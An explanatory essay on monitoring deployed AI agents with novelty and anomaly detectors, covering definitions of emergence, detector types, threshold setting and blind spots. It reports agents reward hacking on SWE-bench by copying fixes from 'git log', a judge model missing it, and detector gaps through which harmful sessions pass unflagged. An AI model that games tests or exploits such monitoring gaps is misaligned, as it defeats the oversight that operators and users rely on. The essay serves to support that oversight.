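# Detecting emergent behaviour in deployed AI models by novelty: thresholds, definitions and blind spots

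## Novelty detectors, reference sets and emergent behaviour

A novelty detector is a program that compares a deployed AI model's behaviour with a record of past behaviour and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit. The technique, usually called anomaly detection, is older than AI models of this kind, and banks use it to monitor card payments and companies use it to monitor their networks. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Novelty detection appeals to people who run AI models because they don't have to describe the bad behaviour in advance.

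Operators need a way to detect novel behaviour because tests before release cover only what the testers thought of. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) offers operators a checklist based on the expectation that users will run into cases outside the test suite. The problem is worse for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent's environment changes unpredictably between sessions and even during one. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) also notes that public test environments such as WebArena and AgentDojo do not yet systematically cover failures that develop over time.

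Agents also interact with each other. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network where copies of the open-source assistant OpenClaw post, argue and vote with no direct human involvement. A developer who tests one assistant on its own learns little about how a large group of them will behave.

### What "emergent" covers

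"Emergent" has several meanings in the literature, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) finds no consensus among them. Under the most common definition for language models, from Jason Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. This definition suits researchers comparing models of different sizes, but it is not much use to an operator who runs one model and wants to know what it did on a given day.

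*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several definitions of emergence, including a property that a model shows without explicit training for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term only for behaviour that a group of interacting agents shows and no member shows alone. For monitoring, the workable definition is broad enough to cover all of these: emergent behaviour is something a model does that its developers neither designed nor predicted, and that appears through training, scale, long tasks or interaction with other agents.

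Emergent behaviour can be useful or harmful. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) observes that flexible collective problem-solving is a main reason to build multi-agent systems. Berti and colleagues worry about harmful cases such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task.

Misuse differs from emergent behaviour in that it starts with a user who wants something harmful, and the model may do exactly what the user asked. Plain errors are also different. They are wrong results on familiar kinds of task, such as a misread date, and developers expect them now and then. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) makes a similar distinction for classifiers, between wrong predictions on data like the training data and data that come from a different distribution.

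Emergent behaviour is not cleanly separate from misuse or error, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) even counts technical faults as the simplest type of emergence. A novelty detector cannot distinguish them because it scores the behaviour, not its cause. A thief's session, a mistake and a new strategy can all get the same score, so whoever reads the alarm has to tell them apart.

### The parts of a detector

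Novelty detection starts with a record of the model's behaviour. For a chatbot, this may be the text of each answer. For an agent, it is better to keep the trajectory, which is the ordered record of reasoning, actions and results on one task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that many failures, such as endless loops or tools the agent never used, leave little trace in the final output. The operator must also decide how much behaviour counts as one item, such as a single tool call, a session or a whole day. This choice matters because a sequence can be anomalous even when each action in it is normal, as when an agent lists a folder, compresses it and uploads the archive.

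The next component is the representation, the numbers that describe each item to the detector. These may be counts of actions, text embeddings (long lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together) or activations (the internal numbers a neural network computes while it produces an output).

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a monitoring tool for agents. Embeddings of raw actions tended to group by the codebase the agent was working on, which is of no interest to a reviewer. The tool therefore uses a language model to summarise each action by its general purpose, such as "search for relevant function definition", and embeds the summary as 3,072 numbers. The summaries deliberately leave out detail, which no later step can recover.

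The reference set is the recorded behaviour that the detector treats as normal. Most methods assume that it is clean, and in practice nobody can promise that. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution of real data as a mixture,

(1 − η) · P⁺ + η · P⁻,

where P⁺ is the distribution of normal behaviour, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the share of anomalies that slipped in unnoticed. The larger η is, the more the boundary of "normal" bends to include them. If an agent was already cheating when the recording began, cheating is part of the baseline. The reference set need not lie in the past, either. Zhong and colleagues compare groups side by side, for instance several models on the same set of tasks, and look for actions that one group takes far more often than the rest.

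The novelty score then says how unlike the reference set a new item is. In theory this is simple. If p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal behaviour at the point x, the anomalies are all the points where p⁺(x) is at or below some small value, and −log p⁺(x) serves as a score that rises as behaviour gets rarer. But nobody knows p⁺ for an AI agent, so every practical method is a substitute for it. The main families are these:

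- Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance from the new item to the closest items in the reference set.
- Density methods fit a probability distribution to the reference set and score an item by how improbable it is. A kernel density estimator, for example, puts a small bump on every reference point and adds the bumps up. The classic versions need exponentially more data as the number of features grows.
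- Reconstruction methods train a model, often a neural network called an autoencoder, to compress reference items and restore them. The score is the error it makes in restoring the new item, on the theory that it restores unfamiliar things badly.
- An isolation forest cuts the data at random places until each item stands alone. Items that need only a few cuts get a high score.
- A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the reference set, such as the smallest ball that holds most of it, and treats whatever falls outside as novel.

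These families of detectors give different results on the same data. Ruff and colleagues tested nine methods on images of handwritten digits with fifteen kinds of corruption. The kernel density estimator separated digits with added stripes from clean ones perfectly. On digits at an altered scale it did far worse than chance, giving the clean digit the higher anomaly score in about 95 of 100 comparisons with an altered one. No method was best on every corruption. Small images are very different from agent trajectories, but there is no obvious reason to expect detectors to be more consistent on trajectories, which are a harder problem.

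The detector also needs a novelty threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm, and someone to receive the alarm. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a bank whose fraud analysts can handle only k alarms a day, so the bank cares how many of the k highest-scoring cases are actual fraud. *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives anomaly detection a similarly modest role in running agents, after traces are recorded and before the search for a cause. The alarm narrows down where to look but doesn't diagnose the problem.

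### Three methods that are easy to confuse with it

Out-of-distribution detection usually looks for unusual inputs to a model. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that should reject a selfie. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe that meets a Chinese traffic sign. Novelty detection, as applied to deployed models, looks for new behaviour by the model. The two methods share much of their mathematics but can give opposite results, because a model may refuse a bizarre request in its usual way or respond to an ordinary request by doing something it has never done before.

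Drift detection tests a whole population for change. Helm and colleagues ask a group of agents the same list of questions at successive points in time, embed the answers, and reduce the group to one number per time point. They raise an alarm when that number falls outside the band μ ± kσ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over a reference window and k sets the sensitivity.

They tested this in a simulation of five agents in an environment where the right answers to some questions kept changing. A band calculated once, from an early window, repeatedly raised alarms about ordinary learning, while one recalculated over the latest 200 steps mostly avoided them. Neither version identifies individual sessions, and a single bad session in a large population would barely change the number.

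The reverse also happens. In describing anomaly detection as an assurance technique, the Alan Turing Institute mentions a content moderation system that starts to flag many more or many fewer posts than usual. Each decision might look normal on its own.

In practice, the most important contrast is between novelty detectors and known-category monitors, which are classifiers or reviewing models that look for kinds of misbehaviour named in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several such monitors, including filters for harmful content, monitors for malicious use and monitors for signs of deception in a model's internal computation. One advantage of these monitors is that an alarm indicates which kind of misbehaviour was detected. They can also catch a bad behaviour that has become common, which a novelty detector may have come to treat as normal.

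Reviewing models are weak at detecting kinds of behaviour that nobody has named yet. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known software faults, some agents had run "git log" to find the official repair in the project's history and copy it. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to a reviewing model, Claude Opus 4.6, it passed the action as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem once they gave it the report that described the trick.

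This example covers one action and one judge, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, and newer judges may well do better. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that such judges will stay unreliable. Still, their group comparison did not need the report. The "git log" actions made up only 2% of the model's actions, but they stood out because that model took them much more often than the others did.

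I would expect no operator to have to choose, since the methods feed each other.

A reviewer who finds a new trick through a novelty detector can add a description of it to the instructions of a monitor that looks for known categories of behaviour. Zhong and colleagues did this on coding tasks designed to be impossible, and the weaker judges improved.

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle customer requests, and the company describes each session by two numbers: how many tool calls the agent made and how many hosts (other computers) it contacted. The reference set has five sessions: (5,1), (6,1), (6,2), (7,2) and (8,2). A new session's score is its straight-line distance to the nearest of these.

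In one session, the agent does a large but harmless bulk job with 40 tool calls and one host, which puts it at (40,1). The nearest reference session is (8,2), so the score is √(32² + 1²), or about 32. In another session, the agent sends a customer's file to the wrong person, using six tool calls and two hosts. A reference session is also at (6,2), so the score is 0. Any threshold between 0 and 32 flags only the harmless session, and a higher threshold flags neither.

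A better scoring formula would not help, because the harmful session has the same two numbers as a normal one, and any formula that uses only those numbers must give both the same score. Adding a third feature would help, such as whether the recipient matches the customer on file. But to choose that feature, somebody has to think of files going to the wrong person, and they could then just as well write a rule for it.

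Calculating the usual error measures takes a few more sessions. Suppose ten sessions arrive in a day, made up of the bulk job, the misdirected file and eight ordinary sessions, four of which score 0 and four of which score 1. The threshold is 10. For comparison, the last column of the table replaces the misdirected file with a session at (6,30), which scores 28 and in which the agent spreads the file across thirty hosts.

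| Measure | What it is | One wrong recipient | Thirty hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all sessions that are harmful | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless sessions that the detector flags | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
| Recall | Share of harmful sessions that the detector flags | 0 in 1 | 1 in 1 |
| Precision | Share of alarms that concern a harmful session | 0 in 1 | 1 in 2 |
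| AUROC | Chance that a random harmful session outscores a random harmless one | 0.22 | 0.89 |

AUROC is the only detector result here that does not depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of the nine harmless sessions that the harmful session scores higher than, with a tie counted as half. The misdirected-file session ties with four and scores lower than five, so its AUROC is 2/9, or 0.22. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The thirty-host session scores higher than all but the bulk job, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

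An AUROC of 0.89 sounds good, and yet half of the alarms in that column are false. Ruff and colleagues warn that the measure can flatter a detector when anomalies are very rare, and advise reporting the area under the precision-recall curve beside it. (Readers who go to the literature should check which class counts as "positive". Yang and colleagues give that name to the normal cases, so a false positive in their sense is an anomaly that got through.)

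All of these figures also assume that somebody knows which sessions were harmful. In a live system, the reviewer reads the sessions that raised alarms. This is enough to estimate precision, but it misses harmful sessions that raised no alarm, such as the one with the misdirected file. Estimating recall therefore requires another source, such as user complaints or a regular sample of unflagged trajectories for experts to read. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends both.

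The example raises three questions. What counts as new, if the answer depends on the features and the reference set? Where should the threshold be set, when harmful sessions are far rarer than one in ten and every alarm takes up a reviewer's time? Which dangerous behaviour will a detector miss whatever the threshold?

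## Theory: what it means for a behaviour to be new

In the worked example, the misdirected file scored 0 because the company described each session by two counts and compared it with the nearest past session. With a different description or comparison, the same file might have ranked first. The literature has several definitions of "new". Some concern causes, others frequency or distance, and others what an observer expected, so they flag different sessions.

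### A different cause, or only a rare result

Since 1980, statisticians have defined an outlier as an observation so unlike the others that it raises the suspicion that a different mechanism produced it. Suppose two sessions each contain 40 tool calls, one because the customer had a large order and the other because the agent followed hidden instructions on a web page. Only the second is a true outlier, because its mechanism was different, though the two logs may look much the same.

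The operator sees only the deviation and has to guess at the mechanism. Most detectors measure only how rare a behaviour is. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to get closer to the cause by using the model's internal activity.

The usual way to make rarity precise is the density rule, which goes back to Christopher Bishop's work in the 1990s. It sets a minimum probability density for normal behaviour. The operator might pick the minimum so that 95% of normal behaviour passes. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that this is one of infinitely many ways to divide a distribution into a 95% part and a 5% part.

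In a large dataset, the density rule can flag behaviour that is rare but not new under the mechanism definition. Suppose the time an agent needs for a routine task follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. About 45 tasks in every million will then take longer than ten minutes. The density rule flags all 45, even though they come from the same mechanism as the rest.

### Density changes with the scale of measurement

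Density has a weakness that more data cannot fix. In the task-time example, the density at x minutes is e^(−x), which is 0.905 at 0.1 minutes and 0.050 at 3 minutes, so the longer task looks far more novel.

Now suppose the operator stores each time as u = 1 − e^(−x), which is the share of tasks that finish sooner. This is a percentile, a perfectly ordinary thing to store, and anyone can convert it back to minutes. To get the density on the new scale, one divides the old density by the slope of the transformation, du/dx:

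e^(−x) / e^(−x) = 1.

The density is 1 everywhere, so no task time is more novel than any other. A third operator might store the logarithm of the time, as people often do with durations. The slope is then 1/x and the density is x · e^(−x), which reverses the original ranking.

| Scale | Density at 0.1 minutes | Density at 3 minutes | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.905 | 0.050 | The 3-minute task |
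| Percentile | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Logarithm of minutes | 0.090 | 0.149 | The 0.1-minute task |

The choice of scale changes which tasks are flagged. If the operator lets 5% of normal tasks fall outside the limit, the detector that uses minutes flags tasks longer than 3.0 minutes and no short ones. The detector that uses the logarithm flags tasks longer than roughly 4.8 minutes or shorter than roughly 2.5 seconds. Only the logarithmic detector would flag an agent that finishes in one second because it copied the answer from somewhere.

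Le Lan and Dinh show that the problem is general. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data, an anomaly detector should give the same verdict after any continuous, reversible change of representation, because the underlying event is the same. Density methods violate this principle. For any density that is positive everywhere and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, Le Lan and Dinh construct a reversible change of coordinates that alters only one coordinate and makes the density at each point equal that score. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

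One example is an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and the rest are blackish. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels spread over a thousand shades and the white ones over a single unit of colour space, so the two have the same density. The density rule instead flags a dark shade of grey that a person would hardly notice.

Le Lan and Dinh concede that nobody chooses features in order to fool their own detector, but they argue that features often come out of a process that nobody fully understands, such as a camera's settings. Text embeddings seem to fit that description too. The formula with the slope applies to continuous quantities, so it doesn't cover an agent's actions, which are discrete. Whether an action counts as new still depends on how the analyst categorises it. For example, "opened a file" may be the most common action in the log even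 though "opened the salary file" has happened only once.

Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in dividing the density of normal behaviour by the density of some background distribution. A change of scale affects both densities in the same way and cancels out. However, someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what the anomalies look like. The plain density rule also relies on such a guess, but implicitly, since it is equivalent to a ratio with a uniform background.

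### High density can be untypical

Density can mislead even when everyone agrees on the scale. In a standard Gaussian, the ordinary bell curve, with 10,000 independent dimensions, each coordinate's square averages 1, so the squared distance from the centre averages 10,000 and the distance itself is about 100. More than 99% of draws land at a distance between 98 and 102. Yet the density is highest at the centre, where it is e^5000 times its value at a distance of 100. Draws practically never land near the centre because all 10,000 coordinates would have to be close to zero at once.

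The same thing happens with sequences of actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps in a session, each a read with probability 0.6 or a write with probability 0.4. The most probable session is 1,000 reads in a row. A detector that uses −log p as its novelty score would rate this session as the most normal one possible, although a person would suspect that the agent was stuck in a loop.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing whether sessions are typical rather than whether they are probable. The test averages −log p over the items being tested and compares the result with the average for normal data, which estimates the distribution's entropy. A large difference in either direction counts as a deviation. In the example, normal sessions average 0.673 per step and vary by about 0.006, while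 the session of 1,000 reads averages 0.511, so the test would flag it.

Nalisnick and colleagues started from a problem with image models. A model called Glow, trained on photographs of subjects such as frogs, horses and ships, assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. Using the typicality test, they detected all the house numbers when they tested ten images at a time, with about 1% false alarms, but only 42% when they tested two at a time.

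The test also failed in some cases. When a different model, PixelCNN, was trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only about 1% of batches of letters, even with 25 letters to a batch. The test measures only the spread of densities, which was almost the same for the two sets of images. The need for batches is a further drawback for an operator, who can't wait for ten bad sessions before getting an alarm. The test also depends on how the data are represented. Le Lan and Dinh note that on the percentile scale every point has the same density, so every point passes as typical.

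### Distance from past behaviour

One can also skip probability and measure distance. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used distance to make novelty the goal of a search. They evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze, and rewarded each network for ending up somewhere new. Their score is the average distance to the k nearest past behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

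where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x in the current population and in a permanent archive. A behaviour enters the archive if its score exceeds a minimum, ρ_min.

On the harder of two mazes, the search for novelty found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit found one in 3 of 40. But this success depended on choosing a good representation of behaviour, and Lehman and Stanley say that the measure has to fit the domain. They described each behaviour only by the robot's final position, because they cared about where the robot ended up. A robot that took a completely new route to a familiar corner would therefore score as familiar.

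Distance also depends on units. In the customer-service example, a session with 20 tool calls and 2 hosts is 12 away from the nearest reference session, (8,2), while a session with 8 calls and 6 hosts is 4 away from it. If the company counts tool calls in tens, the distances become 1.2 and 4, and the second session is now the more novel one.

The choice of k determines how quickly a repeated behaviour stops counting as new. With k = 1, an odd behaviour that has entered the record scores 0 the second time it occurs. With k = 10, it takes ten exact repetitions to bring the score to 0. Adding reviewed alarms to an archive spares reviewers from seeing the same harmless behaviour repeatedly, but if a reviewer wrongly passes a dangerous behaviour, the archive also keeps later occurrences from being flagged.

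### Surprise to someone who knows the design

Artificial life is a field in which people build simulated creatures and watch what they do, and its researchers used to call almost anything unexpected "emergent". Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions in 1999:

- Design: a designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
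- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour, in a different language L2.
- Surprise: the observer cannot readily see how the behaviour in L2 follows from the rules in L1.

Ronald and colleagues applied the test to several well-known cases. Simulated wasps, which build elaborate nests by following simple rules for placing bricks, pass. A robot with one routine for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles ends up following walls, and it fails because anyone who knows the two routines can work out the result. Ronald and colleagues think that simulated flocking birds clearly passed in 1987 but perhaps no longer do, even though the birds behave the same way, because film and game animators have since made the technique familiar to observers.

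Later work formalises this dependence on the observer. *Detection and emergence* (2011) defines emergence relative to a hierarchy of detectors: it occurs when a higher-level detector becomes active where only lower-level ones were active before. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) proves that, for computable systems, measures of emergence depend on the formal theory the observer uses. It also describes a kind of emergence that is independent of any observer, but only in an infinite limit, which is of little use for analysing finite logs.

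The surprise test does not fit language models well, because it was meant for systems whose designers write the local rules by hand. The developers of a language model write a training procedure, and nobody can predict from that procedure, or from the billions of parameters it produces, how the model will respond to a customer's complaint. Applied strictly, the test would count nearly everything the model does as emergent. Ronald and Sipper (2001) help somewhat by asking how quickly the surprise fades once the observer thinks about it. For example, when an agent copies an official fix from a project's history, the surprise lasts about a minute, until somebody remembers that the agent was rewarded for passing the project's tests.

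Ronald and colleagues make a suggestion, almost in passing, that is more useful to an operator. An observer could write down their expectations before watching the system. Surprise would then mean a departure from that record, which a second person could check. The record would also stop people from claiming afterwards that they had expected the behaviour.

### Three places where novelty can occur

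*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) tries to unify such definitions. Its framework consists of a world, an agent that sees the world only through its perception, and a record of everything the agent has experienced. A state of the world is a world novelty if its dissimilarity from every recorded state exceeds a threshold δ. It is an observation novelty if the same is true of the state as the agent perceives it. It is an agent novelty if the agent itself fails to match what it perceives to anything it knows.

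For monitoring, the detector can take the agent's place and the log can take the place of perception. The combinations then describe familiar failures. Boult and colleagues call a new event that leaves the log looking normal an imperceptible novelty, such as a misdirected file that produces the usual two counts. A logging fault that garbles an ordinary session produces a faux novelty. If the log shows a new recipient but the detector never uses that field, the novelty is an ignored one.

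Boult and colleagues distinguish novelty from harm. They measure harm by regret, which is how much worse an agent did than the best possible agent would have. In their test case, a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left and right. When they changed gravity to values the program had never encountered, it balanced the pole just as well as before, even though its internal model of gravity was now wrong. A new sideways force on the cart did hurt its performance, and a stronger force hurt it more. Regret can be assigned only after the fact, so it can't serve as the alarm.

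The framework is general because its users must choose the dissimilarity measure and the threshold, and each set of choices gives a different theory of novelty. Critics could fairly call it more a language for defining novelty than a definition, but using it requires people to state what they would otherwise assume.

### New relative to what?

Every definition so far compares a behaviour with some record or expectation. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) distinguishes novelty relative to an environment from novelty relative to one agent's experience. Under the second definition, two agents can face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. Similarly, a session that is new in one company's deployment may be common elsewhere.

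Suppose an agent at a small design firm queries the payroll database for the first time. Whether this is new depends on the comparison.

| Compared with | Is the query new? | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | No, they contain many such queries | Almost any action has a precedent there |
| This deployment's history | Yes | In the first weeks nearly everything is new |
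| All deployments of the model | No, agents at accounting firms do it daily | Local rules disappear in the average |
| The operator's expectations | Yes, if nobody thought of it | Somebody has to write them down beforehand |
| What the task authorises | Depends on the assignment | A forbidden action can be common |

An operator who buys access to a model can't make the first or the third comparison, because only the developer has the data. The developer usually doesn't know what a particular operator has authorised. The two may therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether behaviour in the same session is new, and both may be correct.

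Authorisation, unlike the other comparisons, does not depend on frequency. An agent may break a rule every day or do something permitted that has never been seen before. Operators who say they want to detect novel behaviour often seem to mean unauthorised behaviour. Where someone can write a list of permissions, checking against it is a more direct way to detect unauthorised behaviour, and novelty is a substitute for the cases the list does not cover.

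### The same action in two assignments

A detector can account for the assignment by estimating the probability of an action given its context, p(x | c), instead of its overall probability, p(x). Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 assignments, 900 about a website and 100 about payroll. It opened the salary file in 95 of the payroll assignments and in one of the website assignments.

Overall, the agent opened the file in 96 of 1,000 assignments, which gives a novelty score, −log p, of 2.3, too low to attract attention. The score is 0.05 within payroll assignments and 6.8 within website assignments. Opening the file is routine in a payroll assignment and possibly a breach in a website assignment, but a detector that ignores the assignment scores both at 2.3.

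Taking context into account divides the reference set into smaller groups. With 40 types of assignment and 25 customers, there are 1,000 combinations, so 10,000 recorded sessions provide an average of ten for each. Ten sessions are too few to establish that something happens once in 900 cases. The operator therefore has to merge similar contexts, which requires another judgement about which differences matter.

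The context can also include too much. If it contains a user's request to send every salary record to an outside address, then sending the records is expected, and the detector would not flag the misuse as new. It seems safer to condition on what the operator assigned and authorised, and to leave out anything someone later persuaded the agent to do.

Boult and colleagues build the task into their measure of dissimilarity, and *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) allows a measure that ignores changes irrelevant to the task. This reduces harmless alarms. But Boult and colleagues also warn against deciding too early what matters to a task, since a new state of the world can affect it in unpredicted ways. Operators who want to catch unforeseen behaviour therefore can't safely filter out everything that looks irrelevant, but keeping it all will leave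 them with many harmless alarms to read.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers ran into a similar problem when they asked whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical emergent ability as one where models given a few worked examples in the prompt do no better than chance up to a certain size, and well above chance beyond it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of arithmetic, where performance jumps at about 13 billion parameters.

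In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how people scored the answers. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that a model's chance of getting a step right can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score jumps. When they replotted results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

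Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. Converting p to p¹⁰ is a reversible change of scale, like converting minutes to percentiles, so whether an improvement is "abrupt" depends on the scale, just as "low density" does.

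The dispute has gone on since then, and several replies try to find jumps that no choice of metric removes:

- Du and colleagues, whom *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes, plotted abilities against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They report a tipping point that remains under continuous metrics, and propose to define emergence by loss instead of size.
- *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. This is a real threshold, though in an artificial task, and it does not show that the jumps on ordinary benchmarks have the same cause.
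- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and the vocabulary of the output.

Berti and colleagues take a middle position in their survey. Continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps, but others persist in individual training runs. These runs fall into two groups, those with the ability and those without, even where the average over many runs rises gradually. Whether the change is abrupt therefore depends on whether one considers a single model or a population of models.

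Other researchers dispute the explanation for the curve more than the curve itself. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the argument that larger models just get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt and following instructions. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

An operator may find little reassurance in the smooth curve. A customer whose ten-digit account number has nine correct digits still has the wrong number, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the customer. But the work of Schaeffer and colleagues gives developers a chance to predict the jump by tracking accuracy per digit. If an operator records only whether tasks succeeded, the jump will look like new behaviour.

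### What a usable definition has to state

A statement such as "the detector flags novel behaviour" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the representation, the reference set, the context and the purpose. Operators often have trouble saying what is normal for their agents, and specifying these one at a time may help.

The design firm could define a session as new if the files it opens, the hosts it contacts and the recipients of its messages (the representation) are unlike those of the sessions that staff reviewed in the past 90 days (the reference set) on assignments of the same type (the context). The firm would use this definition to find access that nobody authorised (the purpose).

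A developer who wants early warning of a new ability would choose all four differently. It might record accuracy at each step of a task, compare the current model with earlier versions, and hold the tasks and tools constant. This method would miss the payroll query, just as the design firm's would miss a sudden improvement at finding software faults.

The purpose is the easiest part to leave out because no formula contains it, but it justifies the other three. An operator can't determine from the data alone whether to record task times in minutes or as logarithms. An operator who worries about agents that get stuck can reasonably use minutes, while one who worries about agents that copy their answers should use logarithms.

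## Theory: how a novelty threshold is set

Once an operator has chosen a representation, a reference set and a context, every session gets a score, and someone has to decide which scores warrant review. Statisticians have known the best rule since the 1930s, but it requires a description of the bad behaviour, which an operator looking for unforeseen behaviour doesn't have. Practical methods therefore keep the part of the rule that describes normal behaviour and replace the part that describes bad behaviour with an assumption.

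### The ideal rule and its missing half

Let p(x) be the probability that a normal session looks like x, q(x) the probability that a harmful one does, and π the base rate of harmful sessions. A review costs r, and a harmful session costs L if nobody reviews it. Assume that a review always prevents the loss. Reviewing x then pays whenever the chance that x is harmful exceeds r/L, and by Bayes' theorem this happens when

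q(x) / p(x) > (1 − π)/π · r/(L − r).

The left side is the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same false alarm rate has a higher recall.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a review costs $5 while an unreviewed harmful session costs $50,000. The threshold is then about 10, so the company should review every kind of session that is more than ten times as common among harmful sessions as among normal ones. If only one session in a million were harmful, the threshold would rise to about 100.

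The company can estimate p from its reference set and make a rough guess at the costs, but it can't estimate q for behaviour that nobody has foreseen. The plain density rule and nearest-neighbour density estimates both implicitly replace q with a uniform background, which spreads novel behaviour evenly over the chosen representation. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) prove in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that flagging everything with a density at or below a cut-off ρ is then equivalent to separating normal data, with weight 1/(1 + ρ), from the background, with weight ρ/(1 + ρ).

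Choosing a cut-off therefore means assuming a base rate and two costs, even if the operator thinks of it as a technical setting. In the example, a likelihood ratio of 10 corresponds to ρ = 0.1, so the company would flag sessions whose density is at most a tenth of the background's. It would never review the session with the misdirected file, because that session's two counts are common in normal sessions.

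Steinwart and colleagues also justify a common shortcut, in which an operator generates artificial sessions from the assumed background, labels them as anomalies and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from real sessions. The operator can then compare two detectors by their classification error on fresh data, without needing any real anomalies. The comparison depends on the assumed background, so if real misbehaviour is concentrated in one small part of the representation, the detector that does better on this test may do worse in use.

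Another approach learns about q from live traffic. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes AdaDetect, which trains a classifier to distinguish reference data from a pool that includes the new data. Live traffic has the density (1 − π)·p + π·q. Dividing by p gives 1 − π + π·q/p, which ranks sessions in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so in principle the classifier can learn the ideal ranking without labels. In practice, the signal is faint when harm is rare. At a base rate of 10 in a million, behaviour that is 1,000 times as common in harmful sessions raises this quantity only from 1 to about 1.01. The approach seems better suited to behaviour that already makes up a noticeable share of what a model does.

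### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's detector has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day it flags 8 of the 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its precision is 8/1,008, or about 0.8%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
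| 0.0008% | 8 | 8 | 50% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. If the detector caught all ten harmful sessions at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, precision would rise only to 1%.

Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The anomaly detectors whose test results he could find had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. He had only one proper report on such detectors, from 1993, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones, but the arithmetic still holds.

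Axelsson thought staff would soon ignore a detector like this. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. He also mentioned old advice for burglars, which is to try the alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

The cost rule leads to the opposite conclusion. At a precision of 0.8%, the company pays about $5,000 a day for reviews and prevents $400,000 in losses. It would still save money if tired reviewers recognised only one of the eight harmful sessions. With these invented costs, the company can afford low precision, and the main difficulty is whether reviewers will keep reading carefully when they see about 125 false alarms for every true one. An operator with less costly accidents or more expensive reviewers could reach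 a different conclusion.

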